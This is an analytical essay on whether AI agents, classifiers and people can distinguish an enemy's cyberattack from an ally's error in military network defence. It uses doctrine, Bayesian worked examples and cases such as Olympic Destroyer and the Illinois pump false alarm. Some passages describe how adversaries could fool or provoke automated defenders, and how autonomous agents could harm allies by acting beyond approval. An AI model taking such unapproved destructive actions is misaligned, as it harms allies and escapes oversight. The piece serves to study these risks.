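# Whether AI systems can recognise context, accountability and allies' mistakes in military cyber decisions

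## The decision, the parties and the terms

Military cyber defence is the protection of the computer networks that armed forces use for orders, supplies, intelligence and weapons. Defenders notice something odd on a network, work out what caused it and decide what to do. The cause may be a hostile state, criminals, faulty equipment, the defenders' own colleagues, or allies whose networks connect to theirs. Simple programs already make some of these judgements. AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools, can take over many more of the steps. How much to hand over to them depends on how well they can tell an enemy's attack from a friend's mistake, how well people do at the same task, and who is accountable when either gets it wrong.

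### One login and its possible causes

The working example is an invented incident. The network at a multinational force's headquarters is linked to an allied army's network. At 02:10 a valid allied account connects across that link. Four minutes later the account issues a series of commands, and a server that handles fuel requests stops working. The duty officer can see the account name, the time, the commands and the server failure, but not who was using the account or what that person meant to do.

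At least four explanations fit:

- An adversary is already inside the headquarters' own network and has forged the record of an allied login.
- An adversary has stolen the ally's account. The login really did come from the allied network, but no ally made it.
- An allied technician meant to shut down a test machine and typed the wrong address.
- The two staffs had agreed to retire the server that night, and nobody told the watch.

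Military planners take the innocent explanations seriously. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), the doctrine for US forces, notes that operator errors, industrial accidents and natural disasters can hurt operations more than enemies do. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) lists accidents and negligence alongside adversary action as sources of threats. It also warns that attackers may use deception to implicate innocent parties, as with the forged login in the first explanation.

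The duty officer has four broad choices, and what each one costs depends on the fact that nobody yet knows.

| Choice | If an adversary did it | If the ally did it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The intruder gains time to reach other servers | Little is lost, unless the faulty commands are still running |
| Ask the ally | The answer takes time, and an intruder reading the ally's mail learns of the suspicion | One reply may settle the matter |
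| Contain: suspend the account or close the link | The intruder loses this way in, and so do genuine allied users | Allied work stops until someone reopens the link |
| Respond externally: disable the machine the login came from | The attack may stop, or the blow may land on a machine the adversary only borrowed | The headquarters has attacked a friend |

Containment takes effect inside one's own network, while an external response takes effect on someone else's. The Joint Chiefs of Staff draw the same line between "internal defensive measures" and "response actions", which US forces take outside the defended network without the permission of the affected system's owner. A standing order covers internal measures on the Defense Department's own networks, and commanders may approve some steps in advance, for people or software to carry out when a set condition occurs. Response actions need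 a separate military order. Some may amount to a use of force, depending partly on how certain the attribution is, meaning the judgement of who carried out an operation and on whose behalf.

So the doctrine already leaves room for machines to act alone on containment. It requires a specific order for external responses, but that is not quite the same as requiring a human in the loop, a person who must approve each action before the system takes it. The public text may be out of date. The Joint Staff issued a revision in December 2022 that only people with Defense Department access cards can read, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023).

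### What counts as cyber friendly fire

Containment can damage friendly systems and operations even when it is carried out on a defender's own networks. Greitzer, Clements and colleagues (2009) studied this problem for the US Air Force at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In *Towards a Research Agenda for Cyber Friendly Fire*, they found no generally accepted definition of cyber friendly fire and proposed one. They define it as a deliberate cyber or electronic action, offensive or defensive, that is meant to protect systems from an enemy or to attack the enemy's systems, and ends up damaging or hindering friendly infrastructure or operations.

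The word "defensive" was controversial. Kamal Jabbour of the Air Force Research Laboratory offered a counterexample in which a new coating hides aircraft from radar but upsets their aerodynamics, and some of them crash. That is a design flaw rather than friendly fire. Greitzer and colleagues replied with the example of an aircraft that drops flares to throw off an enemy attack. A friendly plane sucks the flares into its engine and is disabled. They argued that this should count as friendly fire, even though the pilot was only acting defensively.

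One example came from their own laboratory. Computers at a state university, infected with a worm, began trying to break into the laboratory's network in huge numbers. Administrators called the university, which did not readily know the cause, and the attempts kept increasing. The laboratory then blocked all traffic from the university, the only option its network layout allowed. Its administrators later learned that the block had stopped a joint research project between the laboratory's scientists and the university.

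The definition excludes several kinds of harm. Damage by a malicious insider does not count because it is intended. Mobile phone interference with a wireless network and equipment failure do not count because nobody was targeting an enemy. A later revision of the definition is based on harm to missions rather than damage to systems, covers neutral forces as well as friendly ones, and requires the harm to be unintentional. Under this revision, a defender who cuts the internet connection to stop a data theft has not committed friendly fire, because the defender knew customers would lose service. A defender who mistypes a firewall rule in a hurry has not committed friendly fire under this revision either.

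Some cases don't fit these categories well. The 2009 table of cases lists the Three Mile Island reactor accident under defensive cyber action, along with a nuclear plant shutdown that followed a software upgrade meant to synchronise two systems. Neither involved an enemy, so they fit better as lessons about trusting instruments and about hidden connections between machines.

The exclusion of plain accidents matters most to the headquarters. The allied technician who typed the wrong address was not fighting anyone, so that slip is not cyber friendly fire, but the duty officer still needs to recognise it. "Ally's error" is the wider term for an unintended or badly judged action by a friendly state, force, agency or company that affects one's own systems or looks like an attack on them. It covers both the technician's slip and an ally's cyber friendly fire that hits the headquarters.

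The headquarters can make three different mistakes. It can take harmless allied activity for an attack, which is an ordinary false positive. It can correctly trace real damage to the ally but wrongly conclude that the ally meant it. Or it can harm the ally by how it responds. Only the harmful response is cyber friendly fire, and it can happen even when the headquarters has read events correctly. The laboratory was right about the worm and still shut down its own colleagues' research. A duty officer who wrongly suspects the ally but only telephones causes no harm beyond some embarrassment. A test of whether a system labels events correctly therefore does not show whether it would act well.

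The headquarters can also make the opposite error, excusing a real intruder as a clumsy ally and losing the next server too. Any lenient policy makes this error more likely.

### What allies tell one another

Much of this would be easy if allies always announced what they were doing. Friendly forces exchange plans and warnings to avoid interfering with one another, which is called deconfliction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into a technical and an operational part. In the technical part, planners check whether two cyber tools can run in the same place without breaking each other. In the operational part, they judge whether one tool might draw the enemy's attention to a system where the other was sitting unnoticed, even if both tools work. Coordinating with other US agencies often takes longer than coordinating inside the Defense Department. Deconfliction takes place before an operation,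 so it helps the duty officer at 02:10 only if someone has already done it and the officer can find the result.

US planners also sort networks by colour. Blue cyberspace is what the United States and its mission partners protect, together with anything else the Defense Department may be ordered to protect. Red is what an adversary owns or controls, and grey is everything else. These categories depend on control and protection rather than geography. Smeets (2019), in *Cyber Command’s Strategy Risks Friction With Allies*, points out that a machine in the Netherlands counts as red if Russian military intelligence controls it. Control here means the power to direct a machine to the exclusion of others, which an intruder does not gain merely by being present. In the invented incident, a stolen account would probably leave the allied network blue, even with an enemy inside it. The duty officer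 therefore cannot use the colours to work out who sent the commands. If the adversary had seized the machine outright, its colour would depend on that same disputed fact.

Allies openly acknowledge in their doctrine that they withhold a good deal from each other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that security restrictions may keep partners from fully disclosing their plans to each other, and list traditional allies among the states that may spy on US networks. NATO wants a shared picture of cyberspace to support deconfliction, but it encourages nations to contribute and does not require them to. Some planning may have to stay compartmentalised. A member that offers an offensive cyber effect to an alliance operation keeps command of the forces that deliver it. NATO has since replaced the 2020 edition of its doctrine, so details may have changed.

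The reasons for this secrecy are partly practical. *Five good reasons for NATO’s pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* (2022) explains that an advanced cyber weapon usually depends on a flaw the target does not know about. If the target learns of the flaw, it can easily repair it and make the weapon useless. Sharing the technical details may also expose the spying that found the flaw. An ally can report that an enemy ship sails at midnight without saying how it knows, but a partner checking whether two cyber operations will interfere with each other needs the technical details. So other members may never learn which software an ally used, against which target, or when. The limited evidence suggests that deconfliction has been difficult even within the US government, where spies may want to keep using a flaw that others want to use in an attack.

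Allies share defensive information more freely, and NATO members routinely warn each other about threats. An ally can therefore explain the retirement of a fuel server much more easily than a covert operation that happens to cross a partner's network, which it has strong reason to hide. Smeets mentions two cases in which states acted without asking an ally. US operators wiped Islamic State propaganda from a server in Germany after notifying the German government but without seeking its consent, and the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gathered intelligence on a French espionage platform.

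The absence of a notice is therefore only weak evidence of an attack. An ally may have made a typing error, forgotten to send an email or kept the operation secret. If the duty officer treated every unannounced action as hostile, ordinary paperwork mistakes within the alliance would cause false alarms.

### What a rule, a classifier and an agent can find out

Whether a machine can do better depends partly on what information it can reach, and "AI" covers systems that differ a great deal here.

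A rule is an instruction, written in advance, to take a particular action when a particular condition is met. Greitzer and colleagues describe a tool their laboratory was evaluating, which would shut off a network port when it detected malicious or unauthorised traffic coming from it. The tool usually worked as expected, but when the management system on a switch failed, the tool moved up to the next switch and closed the port there, cutting off every device below. In one instance it would have disconnected an entire building, because it could not compare the harm from the traffic with the harm from the disconnection. In the invented incident, a rule might suspend any outside account that stops a server. Its author could add an exception for scheduled maintenance, but the rule would check only the schedule its author had connected, and would not account for an agreement that two officers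 had made by telephone.

A trained classifier is a program that uses patterns in past data, rather than conditions written out by people, to assign an event to a category such as hostile or benign. It might combine many clues into a score, including whether an account has logged in at night before and whether its commands resemble those in old attacks. This can make it far more discriminating than a rule. However, it uses only the measurements its engineers chose, and it cannot obtain others while assessing an event. If the maintenance agreement is not among its inputs, the authorised shutdown and the stolen account can produce the same score. Attacks are also rare among network events, so even an accurate classifier may raise mostly false alarms.

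Given access, an AI agent could open the maintenance calendar, search the messages between the two staffs, check whether the account's owner was on shift, and write to the allied liaison officer before it recommends anything. This ability distinguishes agents from classifiers, so an argument against classifiers does not carry over to agents unchanged. But the records the agent needs must exist and be accurate, and an intruder who controls the ally's mailbox can answer its question with a reassuring lie. An agent that can also close links and delete accounts can do more damage with a wrong answer than a classifier that only raises a flag.

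The three often work together. An agent may use a classifier's score, and a rule may bar the agent from accessing anything outside the headquarters' network.

The same test applies to the duty officer, who also knows only what is on the screen, what they remember and what they can learn by phone. People may have better sources in some cases. For example, an allied colonel might tell a trusted colleague something that no government would put in a database that software can search. But this advantage comes from access and trust, and the officer loses it if they are new, tired or unable to reach anyone.

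### Three questions inside one

Asking whether AI can "make the judgement" runs together three things that need different evidence.

Recognising the context of an event means working out whose account is involved, what work was under way, what the server does and who will suffer if the link closes. Much of this depends on finding and combining information, so AI systems should improve at it as they gain access to more information. The laboratory that blocked the university interpreted the traffic correctly but did not know about the joint project.

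A mistake is a gap between what someone meant to do and what happened, so to recognise one, the headquarters also needs some evidence of the technician's purpose. A change order for a test machine with a similar address would be good evidence. The commands alone may not help, since a careless ally can type the same ones as an enemy acting deliberately.

Whoever is accountable for closing the link owes the ally an explanation, faces blame or punishment if the decision was careless, and has the standing to put it right. None of this depends on accuracy, so a commander can be accountable even after misreading the incident, and a system could read it perfectly without being accountable at all. If software closes the link and nobody could have foreseen or prevented its error, the ally whose fuel requests went unanswered would still want to know whom to contact. But there may be a responsibility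 gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

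## What network evidence can show about intent

The duty officer at 02:10 can see what an account did, but not why. How much those actions reveal about intent can be partly calculated, as a few worked examples with invented figures show.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events in a day, of which 10 are attacks, and a detector flags 99% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless events. It will catch about 10 attacks but also flag about 1,000 harmless events. The staff will therefore face about 1,010 alarms, of which only about 1% are attacks.

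Harmless events on a network far outnumber attacks, so even if a detector flags only a tiny share of them, false alarms can outnumber real ones. People tend to overlook how rare the thing they are looking for is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small site with 100,000 loggable events and two intrusions a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the site's one security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000, even if the detector caught every attack. If it missed 30% of attacks at that same rate, 58% of alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that a detector's performance is limited far more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it spots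 attacks.

He also worried about the person reading the alarms. Nobody had run experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of control rooms in places like power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Axelsson assumed his rates, and measured error rates are a better guide to today's detectors. But the arithmetic applies to any detector, including a person reading logs.

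Alarms are still useful. In the first example, an alarm raises the chance that an event is an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, which is a good reason to look closer. If a second check were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 10 real alarms and one false one would remain. That independence is hard to achieve, though, because an odd but harmless backup job might trip both checks. At ten minutes per alarm, investigating 1,010 alarms would take 168 hours of work every day, which is too much for a night watch but plausibly manageable for an AI agent.

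Acting on every alarm without checking it first is expensive, but ignoring alarms defeats the purpose of having a detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on a waiting time to address this dilemma.

### The same traces from a friend and an enemy

Now suppose the alarm is real and someone has stopped the fuel server. The only two explanations left are an adversary or an ally's error. Before looking at the details, the officer puts the chance of an ally's error at 5%. This starting estimate is called the prior.

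How far a piece of evidence should move the prior depends on its likelihood ratio. That is the probability of seeing the evidence if an ally was responsible, divided by the probability of seeing it if an adversary was. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, then gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose there is a 5% chance, before considering the network evidence, that an ally caused the incident by mistake. The evidence is a valid account, a series of commands and a dead server. If a careless ally and a deliberate intruder are equally likely to leave those traces, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of an ally's error stays at 5%. A better classifier could not change that using the same records.

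A phone call to the ally might show whether its own people caused an incident. A similar call would have cleared up a false alarm at an Illinois water utility in 2011. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 incidents are friendly and 1,900 are hostile. The ally's staff confirm 90% of the friendly incidents and mistakenly vouch for 1% of the hostile ones, perhaps because whoever answers confuses two operations. They would then confirm 90 friendly incidents and 19 hostile ones. After a confirmation, the chance that the source is friendly is 90 out of 109, or about 83%. Without one, it is 10 out of 1,891, or about 0.5%.

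The result also depends heavily on the prior, and the 5% figure is only as reliable as the comparison used to set it. Knowing what the ally is doing can matter as much as anything in the logs. If the officer knew that the ally was moving its servers that week, a prior of 50% might be more sensible, and a confirmation would then raise the chance of a friendly source to about 99%.

### When the odds justify a response

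Whether the chance of a friendly source is 83% or 5%, the decision also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would cause.

Let *p* be the probability that an ally is responsible, *D* the cost of delay if an adversary is at work, and *H* the cost of harming the ally. Holding back is a mistake only if there is an adversary, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Responding is a mistake only if the source is an ally, so its expected cost is *p* × *H*. The headquarters should respond when

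(1 − *p*) × *D* > *p* × *H*

If there is a 5% chance that an ally is involved, this becomes 0.95 × *D* > 0.05 × *H*. The headquarters should hold back if harming the ally would be more than 19 times as bad as delay. The phone call changes that threshold substantially.

| What the officer knows | Chance that an ally did it | Hold back if harming the ally costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| The traces alone | 5% | 19 times the cost of delay |
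| The ally has confirmed | 83% | about a fifth of the cost of delay |
| The ally has not confirmed | 0.5% | about 188 times the cost of delay |

The officer can use the same figures to judge when a call is worth the time it takes. Suppose delay counts as a loss of 1 unit and harming the ally as a loss of 50. Without a call, the best choice is to hold back, with an expected loss of 0.95. If the officer calls and then follows the table, the expected loss falls to about 0.26. The call is therefore worth making unless the minutes spent on it add more than about 0.69 units of loss on average, which could easily happen if an intruder is wiping servers one after another.

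Research on automated defence deals with much the same trade-off. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) looks for strategies that stop attacks promptly while disrupting as little service as possible. *D* and *H* are hard to estimate and vary enormously from one machine to the next. Greitzer and colleagues, whose work on cyber friendly fire supplied the definition used earlier, imagined powering down a hacked computer in several places. In a payroll office, this would mean people were paid late, but in a hospital the machine might be keeping a patient alive. Another of their examples resembled a real event in which the shutdown of a federal travel-booking system forced thousands of employees to cancel their trips or pay for them personally. The system turned out to hold no sensitive data and should not have been disconnected.

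Some responses do so little harm when mistaken that the officer hardly needs to know who is responsible. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2026) describes software from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, that restarts a suspect program from a clean copy without first analysing the root cause. The design runs four copies of the program, so that three can keep working while the fourth restarts. Little is lost if the suspicion was wrong, so *H* in the rule is small enough that *p* barely matters.

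External responses are at the other extreme. Greitzer and colleagues note that attackers often relay their commands through a chain of hijacked machines, many of which belong to friendly or neutral owners who don't know about the attack. A counterattack on the last machine in the chain would hurt its owner even if the officer had correctly concluded that an adversary was behind the attack. For an external response, the rule's *p* therefore has to be the probability that the response harms a friend, whoever gave the commands, and that probability can be far higher than 5%.

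### Whether pattern recognition can detect intent

A common objection to delegating these decisions is that pattern recognition cannot detect intent, because sensors record actions and the same action can serve different purposes.

This is correct when the likelihood ratio is 1, but it then applies equally to an experienced officer with the same logs. People usually work out what someone meant from other information, such as a work order, a colleague's explanation or knowledge of what the person stood to gain. Much of the limit therefore comes from missing information, and a machine with access to the ally's work orders, a register of current operations and a list of people to contact may do better than a person without them.

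The traces may also differ slightly. A technician who has typed the wrong address might notice the mistake and try to restart the server, which an intruder who wants to cause damage has less reason to do. Clues like this would push the likelihood ratio above 1, although an intruder who knew about them could imitate them.

AI defenders already get a good deal of context, mostly about machines. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model defends a network. The model has administrator passwords, access to the monitoring tools and full documentation of the network's layout. It can isolate computers, stop programs and change credentials. This context is limited to its own infrastructure and doesn't include what an ally's staff had planned for the night.

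Even perfect access would not settle some questions about intent. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that an intrusion meant for spying can look just like one meant for sabotage, and that the attacker may not have decided between them. If the attacker hasn't decided, no evidence can show which was intended. Lohn suggests that if the intruder is itself an AI agent, defenders who capture it might learn what it would have done by questioning it or watching it in a sealed test environment. But its owners could often have changed its instructions remotely, so this would work better for explaining a past attack than for predicting the next one.

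Telling an ally's error from an attack is easier than that, because the technician did have a purpose and probably left some record of it. But such cases are rare and poorly documented. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described an early version of this problem in their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, on why machine learning was so little used to detect intrusions. Errors had serious consequences, good training data were scarce, and there was a gap between reporting unusual activity and knowing what it meant for the organisation. They were writing about systems that learned normal traffic patterns and flagged departures from them. An AI agent that can read a change order closes part of that gap, so the paper is more useful as history than as an assessment of current systems.

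The shortage of data has lasted longer. In 2026, Gijsen and colleagues still list limited attack data as a general obstacle, because published descriptions leave out details such as the timing of each step. Examples of allied errors are probably even scarcer, because neither ally has much reason to publicise them. Some examples will also be mislabelled, because an intruder who was never identified may have been recorded as an ally making a mistake.

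A language model may be able to understand a work order without thousands of labelled examples, but its owners need that many to measure how often it gets the answer wrong. If an agent judged 30 genuine allied errors and got them all right, its true error rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. That is weak evidence for letting it act alone against allied systems. A human officer's error rate would be just as hard to establish from 30 cases.

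Better software cannot fix the secrecy that keeps an ally's covert operations out of any shared register. According to Cisco Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco, organisations with intercepted communications or human sources may hold the best clues about who carried out an attack. They may also be the least willing to share those clues, for fear of exposing how they got them.

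### The forged clues in Olympic Destroyer

Network evidence can be incomplete, and an opponent can also fake it, as the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, showed. Shortly before the opening ceremony, a destructive program later named Olympic Destroyer shut down display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Games' website, and visitors could not print their tickets. It also disabled ski gates and lifts at nearby resorts. Within days, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), research teams around the world had variously blamed Russia, China and North Korea for the attack.

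Each theory had some evidence behind it. Cisco Talos found that a file name and an unusual way of wiping large files resembled those in tools used by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Another company, Intezer Labs, found code that also appeared in tools used by groups researchers associate with China. But some of that shared code came from a program anyone could download, and published reports had described the Lazarus methods in enough detail for others to copy them.

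An automated system then supplied what looked like proof. Many programs carry a hidden record of the software tools used to build them, which can serve as a fingerprint. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes how the company's similarity system compared the malware's record with its collection. The system reported a 100% match with Lazarus and no overlap with any other file, clean or malicious, known to Kaspersky.

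Some of the company's researchers were still suspicious. North Korea had no obvious motive, since Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the ceremony, and the attackers' working habits did not fit Lazarus. The researchers checked the fingerprint by hand and, according to a follow-up on Securelist, found that someone had copied it from a Lazarus file. It listed older programming tools than the ones used to build the program.

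The similarity system correctly found an identical fingerprint, but it would have been an error to assume that only Lazarus could have produced it. Suppose that Lazarus always leaves a certain mark, and that the mark appears by accident in 1 of every 10,000 programs by other groups. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If 1 in 20 of the other groups would forge the mark, the ratio falls to about 20. Analysts can estimate the rate of accidental matches from old files, but not how often a clever opponent will forge one in future.

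Governments took more than two and a half years to make a public case. In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, and accused two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. These are accusations rather than convictions. The UK government (2020) said the GRU's cyber unit had tried to disguise itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

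People caught the forgery by asking about motive and checking whether the clues fitted together. But people at several companies had also gone wrong, and Microsoft had to retract a claim about the program within days. An AI agent could make the same kind of consistency check, and Lohn lists motive among the clues that AI could weigh alongside technical ones. He also expects AI to make forgery easier, since attackers could instruct it to imitate another group's style. The episode is best taken as a warning against trusting any single clue, whether a person or an AI interprets it.

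### Rules that spare friends

The attackers in 2018 framed an enemy of their target. An attacker could pose as a friend in the same way, and a defender who treats friends leniently gives attackers a reason to try. If the headquarters spares any login that comes with a plausible work order, a capable intruder will want to supply one. Detectors that learn from experience have a similar weakness. Axelsson noted in 2000 that an attacker can gradually train such a detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

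The likelihood ratio can therefore change. In the phone call example, the ally wrongly vouched for 1% of adversaries. If intruders learned to exploit the procedure and raised that to 10%, the chance that a confirmed source was friendly would fall from 83% to 32%. The staff might not notice the change, because they would record successful deceptions as friendly incidents.

The best evidence of friendly intent is hard to fake. A call to a known colleague on a separate line is better evidence than a reassuring message from the account under suspicion. The headquarters could suspend the account, tell the ally that it assumes an honest mistake, and restore access once someone has verified the ally's explanation. An intruder would gain much less from this than from keeping access during the check.

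### Provoking the defender

An opponent can also exploit a defender that is too quick to act. Greitzer and colleagues warned in 2009 that an intelligent adversary could design an attack that led defenders who trusted their tools to react in ways that helped the adversary. For example, an intruder could cut the headquarters off from its ally by making the link between them look so dangerous that an automated defender closed it. Gijsen and colleagues, who work on autonomous defence, acknowledge that any such system can harm the mission it is supposed to protect if it errs or is abused.

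The rule for acting has to change to allow for this. It assumed that a response costs nothing when there really is an adversary, but closing the link also cuts off genuine allied users. Call that self-inflicted damage *S*. The headquarters should then respond when

(1 − *p*) × (*D* − *S*) > *p* × *H*

If *S* is half of *D* and the chance of an ally is 5%, the threshold falls from 19 to 9.5. If *S* is greater than *D*, responding is a mistake even when the officer is certain an adversary is there. This trick could still fool a system that perfectly distinguished enemies from friends, because the system could misjudge what the enemy wanted.

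People fall for provocations too, and the 2009 warning was about human operators. An agent's speed makes a mistake more dangerous, because it could close every allied link before anyone on the night watch had read the first alert. Its owners can limit the damage by capping how many links or accounts it may cut without approval and by making each step easy to reverse. Greitzer and colleagues similarly considered changes to a defender's own firewall suitable for automation, because the organisation could repair any damage internally. They considered counterattacks unsuitable, because they are meant to inflict damage and a misdirected one could hit a friend.

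## Case reports of friendly activity and friendly systems hit

The worry that a counterattack might hit a friend has a precedent. In 2008 the US military attacked a website that the CIA was running with Saudi Arabia, and disrupted hundreds of other servers. In three later incidents, in 2011, 2018 and 2026, activity by a friendly party led someone to report an attack to the authorities. People made the first three mistakes without AI. In the 2026 incident, AI agents caused the alarm, and other AI agents helped to stop them.

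### The forum that the military knew was friendly

The CIA and the Saudi government set up a fake jihadist forum to attract extremists and learn of plots against the kingdom. The forum identified potential threats in Saudi Arabia, according to *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated*, a commentary from the Lexington Institute, an American think tank. But the Defense Department said jihadists were also using the forum to exchange information with al-Qaeda fighters in Iraq. The military wanted to close the forum because it believed American troops were in danger, but the CIA wanted to keep it open for the intelligence.

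The Departments of Defense, State and Justice, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, all took part in the decision, and everyone involved knew whose forum it was. Gizmodo's *The Department of Defense Covertly Dismantled a Terrorist Message Board* reports that the plan went ahead despite the CIA's objections and one official's claim that the NSA had no authority to carry it out. The operators attacked the servers that hosted the forum and accidentally disrupted more than 300 others in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

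The two governments lost a source of intelligence, and Saudi and German officials were displeased. The benefit of the attack is less clear. A researcher quoted by Gizmodo doubted that anyone could interrupt such online activity for more than a day or two, and the CIA maintained that the extremists had merely moved to places where they were harder to watch.

Still, the decision was not obviously wrong. If messages on the forum were getting soldiers killed, even a short interruption may have been very valuable. Joseph Wippl, a CIA operations officer for 30 years, was not surprised by the decision. In Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site*, he said the military would always expose a clandestine operation if American lives could be at risk, though informing the Saudis would have been more tactful. The Lexington Institute complains that the government attacked the servers instead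 of asking the Saudis to switch off the site. If the Saudis had agreed, the other 300 servers would probably have kept running.

Ellen Nakashima reported the attack in the *Washington Post* on 19 March 2010, and later accounts differ on who carried it out. The Lexington Institute names the NSA. Gizmodo names the NSA in one place and a "Pentagon unit" in another. Brecher (2012), in *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute*, calls it a military cyberattack. The accounts may differ because the organisations overlapped. From 2004 to 2010 the Joint Functional Component Command – Network Warfare, a military command at Fort Meade in Maryland, coordinated the Defense Department's offensive network operations, and the NSA's director also commanded it. This command is therefore the most likely attacker, although neither the Lexington Institute nor Gizmodo names it.

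The command later became part of US Cyber Command, which remained just as closely tied to the NSA. Chesney (2012), in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*, describes the two as sharing a site, a head and some staff. Many of those staff were trained to keep their work for one organisation separate from their work for the other, even when the actions might be identical.

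Who acted, and under which authority, affects who must answer for the result. Under US law as Brecher described it in 2012, a covert action needs a written finding from the president, which normally goes to the congressional intelligence committees before the action starts. A military operation needs only an execute order, which the president or senior military officials can issue, and Congress may hear much less about it. Brecher argues that damage like the harm to the 300 servers is a good reason to notify Congress in advance, since the views of even a few members might make officials consider an operation more carefully.

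A better detector would not have prevented the loss of the forum. The calculations in the last section assumed that the party behind an incident was either a friend or an enemy, but here a friend owned the forum and an enemy was using it. The officials already knew they would harm a friend, and they disagreed about whether protecting the troops justified that harm.

Software might have helped more with the 300 servers. Neither the Lexington Institute nor Gizmodo explains why the disruption spread, but the operators either did not know what else depended on the machines they attacked or misjudged how far the effects would reach. An AI agent could be good at tracing such connections if it had the right records, many of which probably belonged to private hosting companies. Chesney points out that US rules on using force against al-Qaeda required different levels of approval in different countries,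 and that such rules are hard to apply to a network operation when its planners cannot be sure which countries' servers it will affect.

The Lexington Institute says this was not friendly fire. That is right about the forum, at least under the revised definition given earlier, because the military closed it deliberately after the CIA had explained what the agency would lose. But nobody intended to disrupt the other servers, and if any of them supported the missions of friendly or neutral forces, disrupting them was cyber friendly fire.

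### The contractor on holiday in Russia

In 2011 a water pump failed at a utility in central Illinois. A computer contractor who examined the control system found that someone had logged in from a Russian internet address five months earlier. The contractor reported the address to the Environmental Protection Agency, which passed the report on, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sorry Vladimir, our bad*. The Associated Press (2011) reported that investigators assumed someone had stolen a password, broken in from Russia and caused the pump to shut down. A blogger spread the news, and a minor panic followed.

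The account belonged to Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the control system. He had logged in by mobile phone to troubleshoot while on holiday in Russia. The pump had burned out, which Marketplace (2011) noted happens to pumps from time to time. The FBI concluded within days of the first reports that no hacker was responsible.

Mimlitz could have explained the login, and said afterwards that one quick phone call to him would have settled the matter. The investigators must have known whom to call, because their mistaken theory was that someone had stolen his password.

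That story depended on two mistakes: treating an unusual login as a stolen account without asking the account's owner, and connecting the login with a breakdown five months later. Pumps often fail without being hacked, and little connected the two events except that they happened at the same utility. The delay did not rule out an attack, since an intruder can wait five months.

Still, their suspicion was reasonable. A login from Russia to an American water system is unusual, and a thief using Mimlitz's password would have left much the same record. Marketplace also noted that another reported hack, in Texas, was genuine, and that the hacker had meant it as a warning to improve security.

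An AI agent might well have done better in Illinois, because the useful steps were simple. It could have looked up the account's owner, drafted a question for someone to ask him by phone, and checked how often the utility's pumps broke down. Even a written rule to contact the owner before reporting a suspicious login would probably have been enough. A classifier trained to flag Russian addresses as suspicious would have repeated the contractor's mistake. An agent could have repeated it too if it had been instructed to write up threats rather than test other explanations.

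Early containment might also have worked out well. If the utility had suspended the account as soon as the Russian address appeared, Mimlitz would have been locked out and would presumably have called to complain. The utility would then have learned the reason for the login five months before anyone became alarmed about it. The lockout would have done more harm if he had been in the middle of an urgent repair.

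The false alarm led to an investigation, some public anxiety and a good deal of embarrassment. A counterattack on the Russian address could have done more damage by hitting equipment whose only role was to carry a tourist's connection.

### The unannounced test

On 22 August 2018, the US Democratic National Committee (DNC) said that someone had tried to hack its voter database. Good (2018), in *DNC now says earlier attempt to hack voter database an unauthorized phishing*, reports that unknown actors seemed to have set up a fake login page to collect usernames and passwords. The database held information on tens of millions of Americans, midterm elections were approaching, and Microsoft had recently alleged more Russian attacks. The Democrats contacted law enforcement, and SecurityWeek reports that the FBI was informed and an investigation began.

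Late that night the DNC reversed itself. The page was a security test by a technology company that Michigan's Democrats had hired (Barrow, 2018, *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*). Bob Lord, the DNC's chief security officer, called it "an unauthorized test, not an attack". A 2018 Gizmodo report identifies the testers as DigiDems, a group that admitted to a "misstep".

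The duty officer at the headquarters might face a similar situation. Two organisations were on the same side, but one acted without telling the other, and the result looked like an enemy's work. The testers intended this, because such a test is useful only if it resembles a real attack. Lord said that the test had mimicked several features of earlier attacks on the voter file, and the fake page was reportedly an exact copy of the real page. This brought the likelihood ratio close to 1, so nobody could have learned the testers' purpose from the page alone.

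DigiDems and its client in Michigan knew what the page was for. A shared register of planned tests would have prevented the alarm, but only if they had used it. If an AI agent had found no test in an incomplete register, asking every state party whether it was running one would have been better than assuming an attack. People at the DNC could have asked the same question before announcing anything.

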